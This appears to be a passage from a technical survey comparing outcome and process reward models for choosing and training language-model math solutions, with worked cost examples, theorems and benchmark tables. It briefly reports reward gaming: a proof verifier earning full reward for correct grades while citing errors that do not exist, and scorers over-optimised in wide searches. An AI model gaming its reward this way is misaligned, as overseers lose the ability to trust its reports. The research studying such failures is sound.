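A proof problem usually states the conclusion to be proved. Every candidate can end with that statement, so a label based on the ending does not indicate whether the argument is valid.

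In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' accuracy falls when their proofs must be correct as well as their answers. Former olympiad contestants and finalists of national selections graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On contest problems that also have a final answer, requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A benchmark that checks only answers would not show this difference.

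Final answers remain a rough guide to ability on research-level problems. *IMProofBench* (2025) has 45 questions that ask for both final answers and a proof, and answer scores had a 0.51 correlation with human grades for the proofs. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 75% on the final-answer questions and completely solved 49% of the proof problems, though these percentages cover different sets of questions.

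A proof scorer needs labels from someone or something that has checked the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their verifier wrote an analysis and a grade, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's. Each proof had one label, as in ORM training, but the label depended on the reasoning.

The verifier could also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, earning the full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly even if the errors it cited did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to grade the verifier's analyses and multiplied the verifier's reward by that grade. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's grades stayed the same. The second model assigned the quality scores, so the improvement may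 be overstated.

With this verifier, the system started from 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The procedure involved much more than best-of-N sampling and used far more computation.

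Ordinary selection also works for proofs if the judge is good enough. Dekoninck and colleagues raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36% with standard best-of-N methods and to 47% by ranking the candidates. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as two human graders agreed with each other. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the graded proofs, and it agreed with the human verdict on 88.1%.

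Some small scorers help much less with selection. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on prose proofs with step labels from the Lean proof assistant. A language model wrote each step in both ordinary prose and Lean, and the first step that Lean rejected marked where the proof went wrong. When choosing among 16 proofs of IMO-level problems, the scorer picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. A scorer trained on human step labels for problems with short answers did so 33.2% of the time, and it accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although human graders had passed only 30%.

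Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained the same base model to solve problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at finding wrong steps in proofs. The model never practised judging solutions, so the result doesn't directly test an ORM, but it shows that a model can get better at reaching right answers without getting better at checking arguments.

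Labels from Lean contain errors of their own, because a step can fail in Lean even when the mathematics is sound. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps from the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 26 correct and justified.

### When the defect matters

Errors in the reasoning trace matter little if the user needs only the answer and can check it quickly, for example by substituting a number back into an equation. Outcome labels also take much less work to produce than written solutions. Uesato and colleagues point out that a final answer is one to four tokens long per question, while a written solution is hundreds.

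Reasoning errors matter more when someone reads the solution, or when the task is a proof, where the reasoning is itself the answer. A student who asks about the face masks already gets the right number but may come away confused about why it is right. At a trace error rate of 4.4%, about one in 23 correct answers on easy problems comes with a faulty explanation, and the *ProcessBench* figures suggest that the rate is much higher on hard problems.

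Flawed reasoning can also spread to new models when developers train them on the selected solutions. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering by final answer lets flawed solutions into the training data, so the new model may learn answers instead of methods. When Uesato and colleagues trained the few-shot generator on all its solutions with correct answers, 12.4% of its right-answer solutions had trace errors, even with ORM selection afterwards. When they trained it on the solution that the ORM scored highest for each problem, the rate was 5.5%. The ORM's choices were better training data even though the ORM had learned from the same final-answer check.

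Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a model that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for the problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, and the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one soundly reasoned solution among 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This method requires a separate rubric for every training problem, whereas a final-answer check requires only the answer.

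## What it costs to penalise an error only at the end

A solution that goes wrong in its second line still has to reach a final answer before an end-only scorer can give it a low score. Critics of outcome labels regard this delay as wasteful. Their argument has three premises:

1. An outcome label exists only once there is a final answer to check.
2. Many wrong solutions are already lost at an early step.
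3. A signal at that step would save the work that follows and show where the error lies.

If these premises hold, the delay causes three problems. First, the generator uses computation on candidates that can no longer succeed. Second, as Bhat (2026) objects in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a final reward shows whether an attempt failed but "not where it went wrong". Third, the system has to start again from the beginning because it can't return to the last sound step and try a different continuation.

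### A ten-step example

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and each step has a 10% chance of an error that nothing later can undo. The scorer is perfect. A complete solution is then correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The expected number of steps per correct answer depends on when the scorer can act:

- If it scores only whole solutions, each attempt takes ten steps, so a correct answer takes 10 / 0.349 = 28.7 steps.
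- If the system drops a solution at its first error, an average attempt lasts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 = 6.5 steps, and a correct answer takes 18.7.
- If the system redraws only the failed step, each step takes 1 / 0.9 attempts, and a correct answer takes 11.1.

The differences depend heavily on the length of the solution and the error rate.

| Steps in a solution | Chance of an error per step | Score whole solutions | Drop at the first error | Redraw the failed step |
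|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 11.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 28.7 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 10% | 708 | 226 | 33 |

When the generator is reliable, waiting until the end to penalise errors adds almost no extra steps. With 30 steps and a 10% error rate per step, scoring only whole solutions requires generating about 21 times as many steps as redrawing each failed step. Dropping bad solutions early saves only some of these extra steps, because every new attempt has to repeat the steps that were already right. These counts leave out the computation for scoring, which rises if a scorer has to run after every step.

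### What the delay changes in best-of-N

Plain best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates, so the delay has a smaller effect. With ten candidates in the ten-step example, finishing them all takes 100 steps. Dropping each at its first error takes about 65, so the late penalty wastes about 35 steps. The same correct candidates reach the end either way, and the same one is chosen, because an ORM reads the whole solution and can still penalise a mistake in the second step after the tenth.

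The saved steps can still raise accuracy if the developer uses them to generate more candidates. In the 30-step case, ten complete candidates take 300 steps and include a correct one 35% of the time. With early dropping, the same 300 steps are enough for about 31 candidates, and the chance that at least one is correct rises to 74%. An imperfect scorer would turn only part of this gain into accuracy.

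### Outcome labels can train an early scorer

A per-token outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on labels that depend only on the final answer, but it predicts from each prefix how likely the solution is to be correct. A system can use these predictions to stop weak candidates before the generator finishes writing them.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for stopping weak candidates before they finish, using reward models trained only on complete answers. The method starts with far more candidates than the processor's memory could hold at full length. They all fit at first because short texts take little memory. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished texts, and the system stops a fixed share of them, lowest scores first, and continues the rest. Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors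 to reach the reward score that this method reached on one.

That test used general instructions and mostly measured success by the reward model's own score. An early score can predict the same model's final score without predicting which answer is better. Nikulkov's experiments, described earlier, suggest that this difference matters, because most of his end-only reward models did no better than guessing when they compared half-answers.

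Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, trained a scorer directly on prefixes. They sampled 64 solutions to each of a set of old contest problems, selected 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions, and labelled every step in a solution by whether its final answer was correct. The scorer is a two-layer network whose input is the generator's internal representation at the end of each step. Whenever memory fills up, the system discards the solution with the lowest average score so far. It then chooses an answer by a score-weighted vote among the remaining solutions.

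The table compares this with a majority vote over 64 complete solutions. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved, and the HMMT figures are averages over the 2024 and 2025 contests.

| Generator | Contest | Accuracy, full vote | Accuracy, pruned | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 22% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | HMMT | 57.9 | 64.2 | 38% | 58% |
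| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 41% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 62.9 | 66.3 | 46% | 63% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 51% | 69% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | HMMT | 65.9 | 67.1 | 58% | 74% |

Time fell more than token use because much of the delay came from solutions waiting for memory. When memory runs out, the software suspends some solutions until others finish, and in one test this waiting took up about 40% of the total time. Pruning frees the memory at once. It also tends to remove long solutions. On one AIME problem, incorrect solutions averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300. The weighted vote may have contributed as much to the gain in accuracy as the pruning did, since the comparison changed both.

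Although the scorer was trained only on mathematics, it also raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points on EquiBench, where the task is to determine whether two programs are equivalent. But for two of the three generators, the time saved was only about a tenth, because their solutions were much shorter.

Outcome labels can roughly locate an error. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes a method that trains a scorer on final answers, then measures the relative change in its forecast of success from one step to the next. If the forecast goes from 0.80 to 0.78 to 0.30, the last change is a fall of 62%. When a fall passes a set threshold, the method labels that step as the first error. The method finds steps that make success less likely, but those steps are not always wrong, as the face-mask solution showed.

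### Early scores make mistakes

The ten-step example assumed a perfect scorer, and dropping solutions is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the scorer detects every error but also flags 5% of correct steps as wrong. A correct solution then has ten chances of being dropped by mistake, and the expected number of steps per correct answer rises from 18.7 to 26.1. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it reaches 38.0, which is worse than the 28.7 for scoring whole solutions. Redrawing single steps raises the number only from 11.1 to 12.3 at the same rate, because each false alarm wastes one step instead of a whole solution.

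Early scores are also less informative than late ones. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, give a simple model of why. Treat the final score as a sum of independent contributions with equal variance, one from each of L tokens. The score after τ tokens is the sum of the first τ contributions, and its correlation with the final score is

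√(τ / L).

If tokens contributed independently to the final score, the score after a quarter of the text would have a correlation of 0.5 with it, and reaching 0.8 would take 64% of the text. Real tokens are not independent, and an early error that ruins everything after it would make the early score more informative than this estimate suggests. Cheshmi and colleagues measured correlations of at least 0.78 after 32 tokens, but they were predicting a process reward model's score for the current step, which is much shorter than a solution. Rejecting weak steps before they were finished cut their search's computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without loss of accuracy.

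They also bound the risk of rejecting the best of N candidates at

(N − 1) exp(−Δ² / 4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest expected gap between its early score and any other candidate's, and σ measures the noise. The result assumes that early scores rank the best candidate first on average. Even then, the gap has to be large. With 64 candidates, a gap of 5σ gives a bound of 12%, and at 3σ the formula exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

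*Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of early signal under the same conditions. The generator wrote the first 2,048 tokens of 64 solutions, and the signal picked eight to continue. The first signal removed solutions that resembled others, the second was a separate trained judge, and the third was the generator's confidence. The fourth, STOP, adds a special token and a small trained module to the generator to estimate each prefix's chance of success. Each prefix's training label was the share of up to 32 sampled continuations that reached the correct answer.

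The table shows the average accuracy of the solutions kept using each signal, with gpt-oss-20b as the generator. Keeping eight solutions at random would match the first column on average.

| Contest | No pruning | Similarity | Separate judge | Confidence | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
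| HMMT 2025 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 52.9 |

The first three signals fell below the unpruned average in ten of twelve cases, though several differences were tiny. STOP beat the unpruned average on every contest while using 68% to 76% fewer tokens. Its gains of two to five points are modest for a method that picks the best eight of 64 candidates. It scores them after 2,048 tokens, about a fifth of an average AIME 2025 solution. Either the scores are still weak at that stage, or the first 2,048 tokens often don't determine whether the final answer will be correct.

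A higher average among the solutions kept doesn't guarantee a better final choice, because eight solutions also have lower coverage than 64. Bi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, keeping half the solutions and choosing the answer by majority vote. With the same number of tokens, STOP raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%.

### Errors that the generator repairs

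In the example, the generator also could not correct its errors. Current reasoning models often recheck their work, and Bhat notes that reinforcement learning led DeepSeek-R1 to develop reflection and self-verification. Suppose the ten-step generator later repairs half of its errors, with each repair taking one extra step. Scoring whole solutions then takes 17.5 steps per correct answer. Dropping every solution at its first error still takes 18.7, so the early penalty now wastes more steps.

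Bi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that current models struggle to correct themselves after a flawed prefix, and they cite earlier work. The *ProcessBench* counts from the previous section suggest that whether a model recovers depends on the problem. A system that dropped candidates at the first wrong step would have lost few of the right answers on GSM8K, but more than half of those on Omni-MATH. Some of the lost answers were right by luck and not because the model corrected its error, so the loss would matter less to a user who needs sound reasoning.

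Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed avoids much of this difficulty, because a prefix with an error that the generator usually corrects still scores well. STOP's labels account for such corrections because they come from what the generator wrote next. A detector of wrong steps does not account for them, so a developer who wants to save computation should prune using the predicted chance of success.

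### Branching from a good prefix

Repairing a solution requires a search that can branch. In beam search, the generator writes several possible next steps, a scorer rates the resulting prefixes, and the system keeps the best few and extends each in several ways. Unlike best-of-N, beam search can therefore use its computation to continue promising starts.

When a scorer chooses after each step, it makes many choices per solution, and a mistake in any of them can remove every good path. In early experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing this way raised the share of wrong final answers by one to two percentage points compared with choosing among complete solutions. Their usual method also took a vote over 96 independent solutions, an advantage that stepwise selection tends to lose.

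More recent results show how much depends on the scorer. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, judge a prefix by its *gain*, the change in the chance of solving the problem once a model has the prefix:

gain = P(correct answer | problem and prefix) − P(correct answer | problem alone).

Several small models finish a solution with and without a given prefix, which gives an estimate of the prefix's utility. The results form 280,000 pairs of prefixes, and the Prefix Utility Model (PUM) learns to rank each pair using labels that come only from final answers.

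The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with beam search, where N is the number of candidates at the start of the search. PQM predicts success from the current state and was trained on the same pool of solutions as PUM. The PRM and CRM were trained on step labels, and CRM also links each partial solution to the final outcome.

| Prefix scorer | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
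|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| PQM | 42.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| CRM | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| PUM | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

Widening the search nearly halved accuracy with the PRM, while accuracy with PUM rose by 16 points over the same range. The PRM's decline is over-optimisation again, which here can occur at every step. A search that rewards only validity may also fill up with correct statements that don't help solve the problem.

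The definition of gain probably doesn't explain PUM's lead over PQM. For any one model, computing the gain subtracts the same amount from every prefix of a problem, so it can't change their order. Averaging over several models and training on pairs are more likely causes. The experiment does show that a scorer trained on final answers can guide a search well, so the chance to branch is lost because scoring happens only at the end, not because of the outcome label.

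### When the score trains the generator

The delay matters more in reinforcement learning, where the outcome changes the generator's future behaviour. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because a learner rewarded only at the end has to work out which actions deserve credit or blame.

In the ten-step example, a failed solution contains on average 3.6 correct steps before its first error. A final reward of 0 penalises those steps along with the mistake. Averaging over many attempts gradually separates correct steps from mistakes, because a correct first step leads to a correct answer 39% of the time and so receives more reward on average than an erroneous one, which never does. A step-level check would reveal the difference after a single attempt.

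Prefix scores can provide a check before the final answer. Zhou and colleagues rewarded each new segment of a solution by how much it raised PUM's score, and added this to the reward for a correct final answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks reached 58.1%, compared with 55.2% with the final-answer reward alone. When they removed the final-answer reward, training with the PRM or PQM improved at first and then collapsed, while training with PUM remained stable.

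Rewarding the change in the forecast is safer than rewarding the forecast itself. For example, a hypothetical generator might have to choose between a routine method that succeeds 60% of the time and an ambitious one that succeeds whenever its second step is right, which currently happens only 10% of the time. The forecasts after the two steps of the routine method are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. When the ambitious method is done correctly, they are 0.1 and 1, which add up to 1.1. A generator trained to maximise the sum would choose the routine method, even though the ambitious one could succeed every time.

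Now suppose the generator always chooses the routine method at first, so its forecast before the first step is 0.6. The changes along the ambitious route are −0.5 and +0.9, which total +0.4, while those along the routine route total 0, so the better method scores higher. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the generator's average from the same position. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves in general that rewarding the advantage preserves the best strategy, while rewarding the forecast can lead to a strategy worse by at least a third of the reward range.

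### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues addresses the belief that learning from outcomes needs far more data than learning from steps. It concerns training a generator from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and not selection among finished candidates. Each attempt has H steps and a recorded total reward. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the attempts into two halves.
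2. On the first half, find the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals.
3. Use these to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Train with any method that needs step rewards.

With n recorded attempts, the error in the estimated value of a new strategy is, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) √(C ln(M / δ) / n).

M is the number of reward functions that the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage in a different sense from pass@N. It compares how often the new strategy takes an action in a given situation with how often the recorded attempts did, and is the largest such ratio over all actions and situations. For a fixed C, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts. The number of attempts needed therefore grows polynomially with the number of steps, whereas earlier analyses had suggested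 exponential growth.

Suppose the new strategy takes a certain action with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps, while the recorded attempts took it with probability 0.45. The ratio is 2 at each step, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough. The danger is that errors in the estimated step rewards cancel out, with one step too high and another too low. But if many attempts pass through the same situation, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if they hardly vary from one beginning to another or from one ending to another.

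The analysis by Jia and colleagues relies on four assumptions: the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function is among those considered, the recorded attempts cover the situations that the new strategy will reach, and what happens next depends only on the current situation. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably reflects the training algorithms rather than a basic shortage of information in outcome labels.

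This conclusion is weaker for language models than it looks. A chess position can arise from many sequences of moves, but a language model's state is normally all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state afterwards. In discussing training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C becomes essentially the whole-sequence ratio in this setting. That brings back the factor of 1,024 in the example above.

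The amount of data needed also depends on how the outcome combines the steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that even when the outcome is a sum, replacing step rewards with one total multiplies the data needed by a factor of H, the number of steps, so ten steps need about ten times as many attempts. They also prove that no method can avoid this. If the outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with H. The problem is then like opening a lock with H switches that must all be set correctly. Random attempts almost never open it, and a failure reveals almost nothing about any single switch. By their bound, getting within 1/8 of the best performance can take more than 2^(H−2) attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and 268 million for 30.

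The ten-step generator also needs every step to succeed, but 35% of its attempts already succeed, so it is far from this worst case. The exponential worst case occurs when the data contains almost no successes. Best-of-N also fails in that case because coverage is close to zero.

A learner that collects its own data faces similar limits. Chen and colleagues give a method that needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ under suitable coverage conditions. They also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d numbers, where learning from outcome labels takes a number of attempts exponential in d, while learning from step rewards takes only about d². Fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards, as one would with recorded data, can fail completely because the learner may settle on a wrong reward model that never leads it to the attempts that would correct it.

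## Whether scoring each step picks better answers

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, but best-of-N needs one score per candidate. The system therefore has to merge the step scores, and the merging rule can change which solution it picks.

### Merging the step scores

The usual rules for combining step scores into one score for a solution take their minimum, their product, their mean or the last one. Suppose solution A has three steps that score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98, and solution B has eight steps that each score 0.90. B ranks higher by the minimum or the mean, but A ranks higher by the product or the last score.

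| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.43 | A |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.90 | B |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.90 | A |

The product penalizes long solutions, so here eight fairly safe steps score lower than three steps with a doubtful one in the middle. With the mean, by contrast, good steps can outweigh a fatal one, since nine scores of 1 and a single 0 average 0.9. The last-step rule ignores the earlier scores, although the PRM takes the earlier steps as input when it scores the last one.

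How step scores should be combined depends on what the labels mean. Lightman and colleagues gave their PRM no labels after the first wrong step, so each score estimates the probability that a step is correct if all earlier steps are. Multiplying these scores gives roughly the probability that every step is correct. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so each score estimates the probability that the solution is free of mistakes so far. The last score then applies to the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same possible mistake many times. If a ten-step solution has a 40% chance of a mistake in its second step and no other problems, the score of 0.6 appears nine times and the product is about 0.01.

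The choice of rule has made little difference. Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and solved 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a gap of three problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tried all four rules on 16 candidates from each of five generators. Average accuracy was 65.4% with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last step and 64.1% with the mean.

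### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is from people. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, for which annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The annotators could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, so only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues' human-labelled dataset was much smaller, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

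Software can also label steps by sampling. In Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset, a language model continues from each step several times, and the step's label depends on whether the continuations reach the correct final answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the dataset's four million labels took about 35.6 million continuations from a 7-billion-parameter model.

These labels are called "outcome-derived" because the procedure never checks the step itself. A step claiming that there are two days in a day would still get a good label if the model usually went on to give the correct answer, 12. A per-token outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict the same chance of success, but its training data has one ending for each sampled solution, while Math-Shepherd samples several endings from each step to get a less noisy estimate.

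The estimate can still be a poor guide to whether the step is right. Suppose the rule accepts a step if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. A wrong step that the model recovers from 20% of the time would pass 83% of the time. A correct step on a hard problem, from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time, would fail 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues cite the Qwen team's 2025 paper on the lessons of developing PRMs, which documents substantial noise in labels of this kind and distortions in how researchers evaluate the resulting models. In response, the Qwen team used consensus filtering, which keeps the labels that separate labelling methods agree on.

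A language model can also judge the steps directly. Outside mathematics, Lee and colleagues used labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompt gave the model the correct answer and told it to mark a step as bad if it contradicted that answer, so the outcome influences these labels too.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared an ORM with a PRM on GSM8K in 2022. They sampled solutions from a supervised generator and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by each model's scores. The answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

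Because human labels were scarce, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM's training from the finished ORM, which had already learned from hundreds of thousands of final-answer labels. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a few thousand human step labels to a trained ORM, and they improved final answers very little. When the team also used the scorers to improve the generator by reinforcement learning, the error rates were 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM.

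A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a much larger difference on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They built the generator and both scorers from GPT-4. Using the PRM to pick the best of 1,860 candidates solved 78.2% of the test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N rose, a mild case of over-optimisation that did not affect the PRM.

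The team also tested the scorers on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 candidate answers per question. The AP exams are American pre-university tests, and AMC10 and AMC12 are school mathematics competitions. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
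| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The ORM did worse than majority vote on all three AP exams, and it beat the vote overall only because of the AMC, where it was about three questions behind the PRM. So the PRM's advantage over the ORM was largest on the exams where majority vote already worked well and the ORM picked wrong answers over correct majority answers.

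These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the training sets differed. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM had, while the PRM learned from solutions chosen to be hard to judge.

### The controlled experiment and its baseline

To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. The large PRM stood in for human annotators, which made it affordable to label up to 200 solutions per problem. The experiment compared three kinds of label:

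- **Step labels.** The large PRM labels each step up to the first one it considers wrong.
- **Whole-solution labels from the large PRM.** A solution counts as correct only if the large PRM accepts every step.
- **Final-answer labels.** A solution counts as correct if its answer matches the reference.

In best-of-500 selection, step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than final-answer labels.

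Lightman and colleagues were unsure which of the two outcome-trained scorers is the fair baseline to compare with the PRM. Final-answer labels fit the definition of outcome supervision more closely, but they mark a solution correct even when wrong reasoning led to the right answer, and the team thought MATH may exaggerate this weakness. They considered the scorer trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline, but left readers to decide for themselves.

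The better baseline depends on the question. A test of whether knowing the location of an error helps should use the large PRM for both sets of labels, so that they differ only in how detailed they are. But a developer who has an answer key and no annotators can't get whole-solution labels from a large PRM without first obtaining step labels to train it, so the realistic alternative to a PRM is a scorer trained on final answers. The PRM beat both baselines, so the choice affects only the size of its lead.

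Lightman and colleagues attribute the lead to credit assignment. If nearly every solution to a hard problem is wrong, labeling one more as wrong gives the scorer little information. Suppose 5% of solutions are correct and the first error in a wrong one is equally likely to be in any of ten steps. A correct-or-incorrect label then carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, while a label that also locates the first error carries about 3.4 bits, twelve times as much.

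The same team offers an explanation for the near-tie on GSM8K. In their experiment, a few step labels gave about the same accuracy as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had compared roughly those quantities. The PRM did better when both scorers had many labels.

### Four scorers across 14 subjects

Mathematics has unusually clear steps, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, engineering and mathematics. They trained four scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter model: a scalar ORM, a scalar PRM, a generative ORM that writes a check of the whole solution, and a generative PRM that writes a verdict on each step. The training data came from about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. The table shows the percentage of the 2,063 test questions answered correctly with 16 candidate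 answers per question.

| Generator | Majority vote | Scalar ORM | Scalar PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

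The scalar ORM and PRM never differ by more than one point. The generative ORM is the best scorer for every generator, by two to five points, and the only one that clearly improves on majority vote when the generator is strong. But it takes 0.057 seconds to score a solution, over a hundred times as long as a scalar scorer, because it writes ten analyses of each solution.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative PRM is not competitive. With 16 candidates, this holds only against the generative ORM, since the generative PRM's average is within 0.2 points of both scalar scorers. With four candidates, it is about 1.6 points behind the scalar ORM.

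In mathematics, the scalar PRM beat the scalar ORM when Lee and colleagues trained both on PRM800K. But that ORM was unusual because it did not learn from final answers. Its label was 1 only if the human annotators had accepted every step. It also learned only from PRM800K solutions, most of which were wrong. Lightman and colleagues had avoided training their own ORM on those solutions because they expected the imbalance to cause problems.

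### Why the advantage might disappear

Lee and colleagues offer several reasons for the PRMs' weaker results outside mathematics. One is that longer solutions give a PRM more chances to flag a correct step by mistake. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, a flawless five-step solution has a 90% chance of getting no flags, but a flawless 30-step solution has only a 55% chance.

They also prove a version of this for the product rule. Let T be the number of steps, and let σ² be the smallest average variance of the error in a step's log score. Assume that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated and that the covariance of closer ones is at least −ρ. The expected squared error of the solution's log score is then at least

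(σ² − 2kρ) T,

which grows with length whenever σ² exceeds 2kρ. Their bound for an ORM does not grow with T, but this follows from assuming a fixed ceiling on the variance of the ORM's error. A real ORM might well judge long solutions less accurately. The theorem also concerns the product, while the main experiments merged the scalar PRM's scores by minimum.

The measurements fit the theory only loosely. Across the 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps with each scorer's gain over majority vote. The correlation was 0.32 for the scalar ORM, −0.06 for the scalar PRM, 0.40 for the generative ORM and −0.61 for the generative PRM. Only the last is distinguishable from chance, because with 14 subjects a correlation's magnitude must exceed about 0.53.

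Another reason is that PRMs can penalise solutions that recover from a mistake. Their training usually stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too, and taking the minimum or product of the step scores preserves the penalty for that step. Lee and colleagues tested this on the *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer, 15.3% of the total. The PRMs classified far fewer of these answers as correct than the ORMs did. Increasing the scorer's size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

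Lee and colleagues call these solutions "aha" moments, but some of them are right only by luck, and a PRM that rejects those is working as trained. The ORMs' accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs were not just recognising familiar answers.

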